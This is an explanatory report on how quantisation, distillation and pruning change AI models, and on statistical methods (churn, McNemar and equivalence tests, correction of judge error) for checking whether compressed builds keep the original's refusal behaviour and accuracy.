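# Evaluating compressed AI models: whether testing of quantised, distilled and architecture-searched models can keep pace with deployment

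## What happens to a model between training and use?

Compressing an AI model means making a version that needs less memory or computation to run. Developers do this to lower the cost of serving a model to customers. Hardware companies and volunteers do it to fit models published by others on the machines they have. The compressed version behaves much like the original, but usually not exactly like it, and safety testing has often covered only one of the two. Ferrara (2026) says in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that almost every widely used large language model runs in compressed form, but developers evaluate it before compression and people rarely check it again afterwards.

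### How developers make and test a language model

A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the data, so no programmer chooses them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that deep learning models pick up patterns from large amounts of data instead of following hand-written instructions.

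A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The software keeps intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid recomputing everything at each step.

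Because of this loop, small changes to the weights can matter. Rounding the weights shifts every token's score slightly, but the same token usually still has the highest score. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can swap them, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. For example, a reply that would have opened with "I can't" may open with "Sure", or the reverse.

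Training has two main phases, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports using 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of the company's two current models and 33 trillion for the larger. The resulting base model can continue text but is a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to act as an assistant, first through examples of good answers and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Much of the behaviour users notice, including refusing harmful requests, comes from this phase.

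A safety evaluation tests whether a model could cause harm. Testers give the model a fixed set of prompts or tasks and label its responses. They check whether it could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, how often it declines requests it should decline (its refusal rate), whether its answers carry stereotypes, and how often it makes up facts. These tests are imperfect even when the model tested is the one people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Compression can add a simpler gap, because the weights in use differ from the weights that were tested.

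In this report, a build is one specific version of a model as it runs, defined by its weights, the number format that holds them and the settings of the software that serves it. The original is the model that someone compressed to make a build, and it usually has 16 bits per weight.

### Four ways to make a model smaller or cheaper

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. It keeps the trained network's layers the same but rounds each weight to one of a few values, of which there are sixteen at 4 bits. The software often uses a small text sample, called calibration data, to help decide where rounding error matters most. Anyone who holds the weights can quantise a model, and doing so takes little compute. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that the process took about 50 minutes on 32 GPUs per candidate, or some 27 GPU-hours, for Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model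 with 120 billion weights. NVIDIA then trained the rounded weights further to recover lost accuracy, which took about 1,024 GPU-hours for every 100 training steps. The 4-bit version produced text at 2.43 times the rate of the 16-bit one on NVIDIA's test workload.

Distillation uses a large amount of text to train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The result is a model with its own weights. Developers use distillation because a small model can learn more from a good teacher's full set of probabilities than from the text alone. NVIDIA distilled each of its two Nemotron 3.5 models from the next-larger model in the family, using 1 trillion tokens for each. Distillation does not always produce a smaller model. DeepSeek, for example, trains separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distils more than ten teachers into a single model at the end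 of post-training.

Pruning removes parts of a trained network, such as single weights, whole layers or experts (blocks, only a few of which the model uses for each token). Engineers usually train what remains to recover lost performance. NVIDIA used pruning to make an add-on that predicts several tokens ahead for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, whose main network then checks those tokens together. The company took the equivalent module from a larger model, cut its width from 4,096 to 2,688 and its experts from 512 to 128, and then trained it on 100 billion tokens.

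Architecture search automates the choice of a network's structure. Engineers supply a set of possible designs and a limit on size or speed, and a program scores many candidates and returns the best one that fits. They usually do this when the standard design doesn't suit a particular chip or can't meet a required response time. NVIDIA used the same kind of search to choose number formats for Nemotron 3.5 Super. For each part of the model, the program estimated how much 4-bit, 8-bit or 16-bit storage would change the model's output, then looked for the combination with the smallest total change under a fixed average number of bits.

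One model can go through several of these steps. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is a distilled model with a pruned add-on, and NVIDIA also offers it in 4-bit form.

### What the bits cost in memory

Models are quantised mainly to reduce the memory they need. A model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, more than a single 80 GB data-centre GPU can hold. At exactly 4 bits per weight, it would occupy 35 GB.

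In practice, "4-bit" formats use slightly more than 4 bits per weight, because a 4-bit number has too narrow a range on its own. The software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scaling factor with each block. *QATFactory* (2026), which presents a training framework for low-precision models, describes the two formats that recur in current releases. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. MXFP4, an open standard, stores an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, for a total of 4.25. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model with 70 billion weights takes up about 39 GB, so one GPU can hold it with room left for the KV cache.

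Real files come out close to this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* gives 116.8 billion weights for the larger of two models the company released for download. At 16 bits each, the weights would need about 234 GB. The actual file is 60.8 GiB (about 65 GB), or just under 4.5 bits per weight, because most weights are in MXFP4 and the rest keep more bits.

Memory is an even harder limit for the largest open models, because most of them are divided into experts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, uses only 16 of its 896 experts, or 104 billion weights, for each token. The machine still has to keep all 2.8 trillion in memory, which takes 5.6 TB at 16 bits per weight and about 1.5 TB at 4.25 bits. Using fewer bits also makes generation faster, because the chip has to read the active weights from memory for every token.

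### Who compresses the model, and who is in a position to test it

A developer that serves a compressed build of its own model has the original, the test sets and the hardware it needs to compare the two. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Super at both 16 and 4 bits and ran 36 benchmarks on each. The 4-bit build kept a median of 99.62% of the original's score, but some individual scores changed much more. On a test of banking customer service the score fell from 18.88 to 17.78, about 94% of the original, while on a test of office work it rose from 49.98 to 55.74. The larger limitation is what NVIDIA chose to measure. In a related comparison of two cache settings for the 4-bit build, it lists 35 benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics, images, translation and long documents, but none measures how often the model declines a harmful request. NVIDIA does publish both builds, whereas customers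 of a hosted service receive only text and have no direct way to see how many bits the model uses.

A smaller sibling is a separate model rather than a copy of the large one. DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion weights) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) in separate runs. At their highest effort settings, Flash and Pro score 91.6 and 93.5 on a coding benchmark, but 34.1 and 57.9 on a test of short factual questions. Nobody could have predicted the second gap from the first. Siblings can also differ in post-training. NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3.5 Super two-stage fine-tuning that included safety, several kinds of reinforcement learning and a final round of distillation from specialist teachers. Its sibling Lightning received one stage of fine-tuning and one kind of reinforcement learning. A refusal rate measured on Super is therefore weak evidence about Lightning.

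The link between testing and use is weakest when a third party compresses weights that a developer has put online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but quantising one can take a single command. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) observes that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, often from third parties, and that people usually check only their capability.

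Kimi K3 shows how quickly such copies appear. Moonshot announced the model in mid-July 2026 and published the weights afterwards (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). On 14 August NVIDIA put its own version, *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026), on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and offered it to companies as ready to deploy. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, made by a group of volunteers, compresses the model further, storing the experts at 2.5 bits per weight so that the model fits on a single server with eight GPUs. Both copies carry the name Kimi K3, but the scores Moonshot published are for the original model.

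Responsibility for testing tends to fall on the deployer, at the end of this chain. The inference company FriendliAI hosts a third-party build made with Intel's quantisation tool, whose accompanying notes advise developers to run safety tests before deploying any application of it. This is sensible, because only the deployer knows the final use. But a small firm that chose a compressed model to save money is the least likely to have its own safety tests, and it may well assume that the original developer's results still apply. The original developer cannot step in later, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

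### Models trained for 4-bit use

Some developers avoid much of the problem through quantisation-aware training, which means training the model in the format they intend to ship. In DeepSeek's version, the training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the expert weights. At each step it rounds these weights to 4 bits, computes the model's output with the rounded values, and applies the resulting correction to the master copy. Over many steps the weights settle at values where rounding does little harm. When the model generates practice answers for reinforcement learning, DeepSeek loads real 4-bit weights instead of simulating them, so that the rewarded behaviour is that of the deployed model. The finished chat models use 4 bits for the experts and 8 for most of the rest, and DeepSeek labels them as a mixture on its download page.

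Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in this way from the fine-tuning stage onward, with MXFP4 weights. OpenAI did the same in post-training for its 2025 open-weight models and is the most explicit about testing. It states on the download page for *gpt-oss-120b* that it ran all evaluations with the same MXFP4 quantisation that it shipped. A user of the model needs this assurance rather than DeepSeek's assurance of consistency, which concerns the answers sampled during training.

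The original release of such a model is already a 4-bit build, so there is no untested rounding between the developer's results and the download. That advantage is lost if people alter the download. Kimi K3 was already a 4-bit model when NVIDIA converted it to a different 4-bit format and QuantTrio reduced it to 2.5 bits. The serving software can also differ between hosts, even when the weights are identical.

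### What keeping pace demands

Testing keeps pace with deployment if someone has tested the version people run, for behaviour that compression could have changed, before people rely on it. A developer can test the wrong version by evaluating a model at 16 bits and serving it at 4. Ferrara's modest remedy is for every evaluation to name the precision and configuration of the version tested, because the results hold only for that version. A developer can also test the right version but measure the wrong things, for example by running dozens of ability benchmarks without counting refusals. Ferrara makes a similar complaint about safety tests, which consist largely of short exchanges and seldom sample long, open-ended answers.

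The remaining difficulty is time. NVIDIA could produce a candidate 4-bit version of a 120-billion-weight model in under an hour, and its Nemotron 3.5 release had nine downloads: six versions of the two models and three add-ons for faster generation. Anyone may now compress the 16-bit versions again.

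## How can one tell whether a compressed model still behaves like the original?

Developers usually vouch for a compressed model by running it on the same benchmarks as the original and comparing the average scores, as NVIDIA did with its 16-bit and 4-bit builds. But two models can get the same average by answering different questions correctly, so testers have to compare them answer by answer to tell whether they behave alike. They also have to work out how much of the difference would have appeared without compression.

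### How changed answers cancel out

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) is the standard demonstration that a compressed model can roughly match the original's average accuracy while answering many questions differently. Six quantisation methods were tested on seven sets of questions, and all kept average accuracy within about 2 points of the 16-bit original. Yet with five of them, many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% of the total. The sixth, an 8-bit method that rounds the weights but leaves the intermediate results at 16 bits, changed almost none.

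Answers that change from right to wrong are largely offset by answers that change from wrong to right, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to models being less sure of their wrong answers. When Llama 2 70B answers an exam question correctly, its first choice leads its second by 0.76 in probability on average, against 0.43 when it answers wrongly, so rounding changes wrong answers more easily. In one 4-bit build of that model, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones. This higher rate helps balance the gains and losses because, on a question with four options, a wrong answer that changes has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right, while a right answer that changes always becomes wrong.

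A compressed model can match the original's accuracy while getting very different questions right. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, prove that two models with 60% accuracy may both be right on as few as 20% of the questions. In that extreme case, 80% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and found that the typical share of changed answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. One vendor's recent compressed versions changed about a third as many answers as volunteers' compressed versions of 2023 models, but the ratio was about five to one for both. The sample includes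 only comparisons that people happened to publish, so it doesn't show the average effect of quantisation.

Even a compressed model that scores higher than the original may behave differently. *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026) reports that one quantisation method raised the average accuracy of medical models from 31.8% to 36.8%, but the compressed models chose the same answer as the originals only 48.7% of the time.

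How much changed answers matter depends on the use. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the real task closely resembles the benchmark, and they treat such changes as a warning sign that may or may not lead to visible harm. The warning seems useful for safety testing. A developer may have checked that the original model refuses several hundred specific requests that once got through, but an unchanged average refusal rate does not show that the compressed model still refuses them.

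### Measures of change

Suppose testers send the same 400 harmful requests to the original model and the compressed one, and label each reply as a refusal or as compliance. The original refuses 320 requests. The compressed model complies with 20 of those 320 but refuses 20 that the original complied with, so it also refuses 320.

- Churn is the share of prompts whose label differs in either direction. Here it is 40 out of 400, or 10%.
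- The paired shift is the difference between the two rates on the same prompts. Here it is zero.
- The conditional flip rate is the share of the original's refusals that become compliance. Here it is 20 out of 320, or about 6%.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, use the conditional flip rate as their main measure. When they stored the KV cache of Mistral-7B at 4 bits, the model lost 15.2% of its refusals on one set of harmful requests, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. The conditional flip rate should be reported with the paired shift because it does not count new refusals. In the example, it is above zero even though the overall refusal rate has not changed.

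KL divergence compares the builds one step earlier, before the software picks a token. At each position in a text, the original gives every possible next token *v* a probability *p(v)*, and the compressed build gives it *q(v)*. The divergence at that position is

KL = Σ *p(v)* × ln( *p(v)* / *q(v)* ),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Testers then average it over many positions. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it needs no labelled answers, which makes it cheap.

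KL divergence is a poor guide to which of a model's decisions changed after compression. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, and the original model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the compressed model gives them 55% and 45%, the KL divergence is about 0.005 and the first token is still more likely. If the original gives 52% and 48% and the compressed model gives 47% and 53%, the divergence is again about 0.005, but the second token is now more likely.

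Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, recommends a different measure, total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between *p* and *q*. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, it came close to the share of positions at which the preferred token changed (median ratio 1.05). Estimating that share from KL divergence requires taking the square root and multiplying by a factor that varied fourfold between models and texts. Comparing KL figures from different models or texts can therefore be misleading.

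KL divergence also doesn't show whether the changes are improvements. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested 28 quantised builds of one Qwen model. Across all 28, higher divergence went with a lower average benchmark score (a correlation of −0.72). Among the 17 builds closest to the original, that correlation was zero, although divergence still closely tracked the number of changed answers. The pattern was similar but weaker in a second model. The researchers work at ByteShape, a company that makes quantised models, so they have a stake in how people rank such models. But the result is plausible because a benchmark score depends on both how many answers change and whether they become right or wrong, and KL divergence mostly measures how many change.

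*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) shows that the standard routine for computing KL divergence in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can return negative values, which are mathematically impossible. The errors are worst for the compressed models closest to the original, where testers most need precision.

### Testing for a difference

The two refusal rates in the example were equal. Usually they differ a little, and testers need to know whether chance could explain the difference. The standard tool for this is McNemar's test, from 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon adapted it to compressed models in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026).

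1. Run both builds on the same prompts and label every reply.
2. Set aside the prompts on which the labels agree, since they carry no information about which build refuses more.
3. Among the rest, count the refusals that the compressed build lost and the refusals that it gained.
4. If compression had no net effect, each changed prompt would be equally likely to fall in either group, like the toss of a fair coin. Calculate how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. This is the p-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

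With 28 refusals lost and 12 gained, the p-value is about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 lost and 20 gained, it is 1. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test, which detects only a loss of accuracy. A two-sided test makes more sense for refusals, because a model that starts refusing harmless requests has changed too.

Kübler and colleagues tested two 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. The first, which had 8-bit weights and intermediate results, changed 8.7% of the answers and lost no accuracy. The second, which kept the original weights but used 8 bits for the KV cache and the attention calculation, changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy (p ≈ 0.00002). The share of changed answers, or churn, was nearly the same in both, so a rule that rejects any build above a fixed level of churn would have treated a harmless change and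 a harmful one alike. Kübler and colleagues make this criticism of Dutta and colleagues. It is fair if the worry is that the model got worse, but it has less force if the aim is a replacement that behaves the same on each prompt.

### Testing for sameness

A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not find a difference between the compressed model and the original, and a small test rarely finds one. It is often misread as proof that nothing changed. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by more than a set margin, so too little data cannot establish that they behave the same.

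1. Before testing, fix an equivalence margin, the largest shift that would still not matter.
2. Run both builds on the same *n* prompts, and calculate the churn and the paired shift *d*.
3. Calculate the standard error, √((churn − *d*²) / *n*).
4. Form the 90% interval, which is *d* plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.
5. Call the builds equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

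The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% chance of error.

With 400 prompts, 10% churn and no observed shift, the standard error is √(0.10 / 400), or 1.58 percentage points, so the 90% interval is about plus or minus 2.6 points. The build therefore passes if the margin is 3 points but fails if it is 2. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1 point would take about 2,700 prompts, from 0.10 × (1.645 / 0.01)².

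The two tests measure different things, so all four combinations of results can occur. The table gives invented examples, each with 10% churn and a margin of 3 points.

| Prompts | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Shift towards compliance (points) | McNemar p-value | 90% interval (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 4.0 | 0.34 | −1.2 to 9.2 | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 28 | 12 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 1.4 to 6.6 | Different |
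| 400 | 20 | 20 | 0.0 | 1.00 | −2.6 to 2.6 | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 550 | 450 | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Different, but within the margin |

The first row is the dangerous one because the test found no significant difference, yet the build may comply with 9% more of the harmful requests. Singh found that most published comparisons are inconclusive in this way. With a margin of 2 points, about 70% of the comparisons for the older builds and 78% for the newer ones showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

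A test needs more prompts than the width of the interval suggests. With 2,700 prompts and a margin of 1 point, a build would pass only if the observed shift were exactly zero, and even two identical refusal rates will differ a little in a sample. Singh's planning formula allows for this:

*n* = churn × ((1.645 + 0.842) / margin)².

At 10% churn and a margin of 1 point, the formula gives about 6,200 prompts. A build with no true shift would then pass 60% of the time, not 80% as Singh states, because the observed shift can fall outside the margin in either direction. Reaching 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which raises the number of prompts to about 8,600.

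No formula gives the margin, so evaluators have to judge how much extra harm is acceptable. A margin of 5 percentage points on refusals allows up to 50 additional harmful replies per 1,000 harmful requests, which might be tolerable for rude jokes but would not be for help with weapons. Developers seldom choose a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them.

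### Rare failures

Some failures are so rare that neither build shows one during the test. Churn is then zero, and the formula above gives an interval of zero width, which overstates the certainty. The rule of three gives a better estimate, with a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n* after *n* prompts without a failure. If a build fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of *n* prompts in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

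For 400 prompts the bound is 0.75%, so a service that received a million such requests could still fail 7,500 times. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 prompts without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. The same rule applies to the conditional flip rate, where *n* is the number of prompts the original refused.

All this assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what the model will face. Test sets rarely are, and attackers search for prompts that work. The bound then holds only for requests like those in the test.

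### Change that compression did not cause

Labels can also change without any compression. Kübler and colleagues ran the same 16-bit model twice, and 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. When they changed the serving software or the hardware, between 2.4% and 2.8% switched. The order in which a chip adds numbers affects how it rounds them, and that is enough to change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens.

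Drawing tokens at random has a much larger effect. Temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most probable token. At a fairly low temperature of 0.3, about 20% of the same model's answers on a large exam differed from its answers at zero. Testers can avoid this by always taking the most probable token, but users may have a different setting. Testers can instead sample several replies per prompt from each build and compare the averages. Ten replies to each of 400 prompts still cover only 400 prompts, so testers have to count each prompt, rather than each reply, as one observation when they calculate the confidence interval.

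Testers need a baseline for harmless change. One option is to run the original model twice and compare the outputs. But if the software always picks the most probable token, the rerun may change nothing, so it won't show the effect of a tiny disturbance to the weights. Testers can use an 8-bit build as the baseline instead. In Kaya's study, an 8-bit build changed 3–10% of the labels with no clear net shift. If a 4-bit build changes a similar share with no net shift, there is little reason to attribute any particular changed answer to the drop from 8 bits to 4.

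However, an 8-bit build can also degrade a model. Kübler and colleagues found a significant loss of 0.61 points in an 8-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B, and Dutta and colleagues found that one 8-bit build of Yi-34B changed more than a third of the original's right answers. An 8-bit build therefore has to pass its own equivalence test before it serves as a baseline.

The choice of calibration data also introduces chance. Singh compared two popular 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using five samples of calibration text. In 5 of 8 comparisons, changing the sample alone reversed which method scored higher. A result for one build is therefore weak evidence about other builds made by the same method.

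### Errors in the labels

Everything so far depends on the labels being correct, but even simple scoring rules can distort them. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's replies to a set of mathematics problems, measured accuracy on the same replies rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. It is harder to write a rule for whether a long reply is harmful, so testers often have another language model judge it.

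An AI judge makes two kinds of error: it misses some harmful replies and flags some harmless ones. Suppose it catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 20% of replies are truly harmful, the judge will report 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 22%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to undo the error. People label a sample of replies, which gives estimates of the two rates, and then

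true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this is (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which recovers the 20% rate. The corrected rate needs a wider interval because the human sample is limited.

When testers compare two builds, a judge that errs equally on both makes a real shift look smaller. In this example, a true shift of 5 points would appear as 4.25. Unequal errors are worse because they can make the compressed build look safer when nothing has changed. If the judge detects only 80% of that build's harmful replies, perhaps because they are less fluent, the measured harmful-reply rate will be 20% for the compressed build and 22% for the original. Testing with more prompts will only make this wrong result look more certain.

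*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real models. On biology questions, judges were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's, and applying the same correction to both produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Those two models were unrelated. A compressed model usually writes much more like its original, so the problem should be smaller. But testers cannot assume this, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges validated on one model's replies become less reliable on another's.

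The remedy is to have people label replies from both builds without knowing which build produced each one, though they need not read every reply. Kaya labelled every pair of replies that the judge had scored differently and a random sample of the pairs it had scored alike. The judge agreed with the human labels on 78–90% of replies.

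## Which abilities does quantisation damage?

Most research on quantisation measures abilities, because software can check a mathematics answer or run code without a judge. The loss depends mainly on the number of bits. Builds at 8 bits lose almost nothing. Careful 4-bit builds of models with at least 7 billion weights usually lose a point or two on common tests. Smaller models lose more, and so do some large ones on very long inputs or in languages other than English. At 3 bits the loss varies widely with the method, and at 2 bits most models fail almost completely.

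### The arithmetic of rounding

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the weights into groups and lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of each group. With *b* bits there are 2ᵇ levels, so, as Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, define it,

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᵇ − 1).

A group of weights might run from −0.30 to 0.45. At 4 bits it has 16 levels with 15 steps between them, so each step is 0.75 / 15, or 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies 8.4 steps above the bottom. The software rounds this to 8, stores it, and later reads it back as −0.30 + 8 × 0.05, which is 0.10. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, or 0.025. The step would be about 0.003 at 8 bits, 0.107 at 3 bits and 0.25 at 2 bits, where the only levels are −0.30, −0.05, 0.20 and 0.45.

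Adding one weight of 1.95 to the group increases the range to 2.25 and the 4-bit step to 0.15. The largest possible error for every weight in the group triples to 0.075, and the weight of 0.12 now becomes 0.15. Engineers call such extreme values outliers, and much of the work on quantisation aims to limit the harm they do.

Smaller groups help because an outlier coarsens the grid for fewer other weights: 31 in a group of 32, compared with 127 in a group of 128. But each group needs its own stored scale, so smaller groups take more storage. In Kaya's tests, groups of 64 took 4.5 bits per weight and groups of 32 took 5.0. Qwen2.5-3B stayed closer to the original model with groups of 32. The probability it gave to each token of the original's own replies fell by 10% on average, compared with 13% for groups of 64.

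Mixed precision, which gives more bits to the parts that rounding damages most, also helps. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, has 375 billion weights, 97% of them in its experts. Rounding only the experts to 8 bits cut the weights from 706 to 364 GiB and left the average of three benchmarks unchanged. Rounding most of the other layers as well saved just 6 GiB more, and the average fell by 0.88 points.

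### GPTQ, AWQ and K-quants

Round-to-nearest treats every weight alike. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use calibration data to reduce the effect of rounding on the model's output.

GPTQ compensates for rounding errors as it works through a layer's weights in order. After rounding some weights, it adjusts those it has not yet rounded so that the layer's output on the calibration text changes as little as possible. For example, if two weights usually receive similar inputs and rounding lowers the first by 0.02, raising the second by about 0.02 cancels most of the effect. Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022) report in *GPTQ* that the method can quantise a model with 175 billion weights in about four GPU-hours.

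*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few weights matter far more than the rest. Rounding the weights of an older model, OPT-6.7B, to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weights that receive the largest inputs at 16 bits brought perplexity down to 11.39. Keeping the largest 1% of weights instead brought it down only to 22.37, and keeping a random 1% gave no improvement.

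Storing a scattered 1% of weights at 16 bits is awkward for the hardware, so AWQ scales the important weights up and then rounds all the weights. In the example above, doubling 0.12 gives 0.24, which rounds to 0.25. The software halves the matching input, so the weight acts as 0.125, and its error is 0.005 instead of 0.02. Doubling the important weights in OPT-6.7B gave a perplexity of 11.92. Multiplying them by four gave 12.36, because more of them exceeded their group's range and made the rounding grid coarser for the other weights in the group. AWQ therefore searches for the best factor in each layer.

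People who run models on their own computers often use K-quants, a family of formats in the free program llama.cpp, which stores models as GGUF files. Kurt (2026) explains in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* that a K-quant divides the weights into super-blocks of 256 and splits these into smaller groups. Each group has its own scale, and the software usually rounds the scales too, to save space. The last letter of a name such as Q4_K_M stands for small, medium or large, and the larger versions use more bits to preserve accuracy.

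Calibration text determines which errors GPTQ and AWQ minimise. Kurtić and colleagues found that calibrating on random tokens was good enough for an 8-bit version of an 8-billion-parameter model but lowered accuracy at 4 bits. Developers now often calibrate on examples of the work they expect the model to do. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes calibrating on 1,000 records of long agent sessions, mostly in software engineering, with 32,768 tokens each.

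Models divided into experts need extra care during calibration. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each token reaches only 8 of the 192 experts in a layer, so some experts may receive very few calibration tokens. The developers therefore sent every calibration token through every expert, to make sure that none would receive much larger values in use than it had in calibration.

### Four-bit floating point

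The 4-bit formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 use unevenly spaced values. Before scaling, these are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. They are closest together near zero, where most weights lie.

MXFP4 is coarser than NVFP4 because its blocks are twice as large and its scales must be powers of two. If the largest weight in a block is 0.45, a scale of 1/16 puts the top level at 0.375, so that weight is clipped to 0.375. The next scale up, 1/8, raises the top level to 0.75 and leaves part of the grid unused. NVFP4 allows scales in between, so its top level can fall close to 0.45. In Kaya's tests, MXFP4 had the largest loss of all the formats that worked. The probability of the original model's tokens fell by 23% on average in Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 13% for ordinary 4-bit rounding in groups of 64. Kaya did not test NVFP4.

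These formats are attractive because NVIDIA's newest chips can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. To use this feature, software has to round the activations (the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer) to 4 bits, as well as the weights. Activations are harder to round than weights because some are up to 100 times larger than the average.

The damage depends on the method. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-weight reasoning model on mathematics, science and code in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*. With only the weights at 4 bits, it lost 0.82 points on average. With weights, activations and KV cache all at 4 bits, it lost 2.33 points under the best method and 12.19 under plain MXFP4. The largest K2-Horizon model lost 0.74 points on three benchmarks with both weights and activations in NVFP4, but gained 0.75 when the activations stayed at 16 bits. Its developers attribute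 the loss to quantising the activations. They may be right, but each score comes from a single run, and the gain was about as large as the loss, which suggests that chance contributed to both.

A model's design can also make rounding easier. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean and English model whose layers suppress outliers. On eleven tasks, the model scored 78.95 at 8 bits and 78.19 in NVFP4.

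### Rounding afterwards or training with rounded weights

GPTQ, AWQ and K-quants all round a finished model in ways designed to minimise the damage. Quantisation-aware training instead lets the whole network adapt to the rounding. A related method, quantisation-aware distillation, trains a rounded copy of a finished model to match the original's outputs.

Training can recover quality lost through simple rounding. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that rounding Laguna XS.2 directly to NVFP4 noticeably reduced quality, even with some layers at 8 bits, but that the remaining loss was marginal after distillation. The developers didn't need distillation for their ordinary 4-bit build, which used AWQ and kept the last 10 of 40 layers at 8 bits.

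The disadvantage is that training takes far more computation than rounding. NVIDIA used 200 steps of distillation for the 4-bit build described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. Volunteers who shrink downloaded models rarely have the computing power for that, so third-party builds are more likely to rely on rounding alone.

### Knowledge, reasoning and code

Kurtić and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. On a standard set of tests, 8-bit builds kept 99.75% of the original's score on average and 4-bit builds kept 99.36%. On MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, 4-bit quantisation lowered the smallest model's score from 68.3 to 66.9 and the largest model's from 87.4 to 87.2. On a set of short programming problems, it lowered the smallest model's score from 67.3 to 67.1 and the largest model's from 86.8 to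 85.1.

Quantisation might damage reasoning models more than others, because they write thousands of tokens before answering and each step depends on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. At 4 bits, with only the weights rounded, most losses were small: 1.36 points for the smallest model and 0.82 for one with 32 billion weights, using the better method for each. At 3 bits, the same two models lost 10.65 and 3.23 points.

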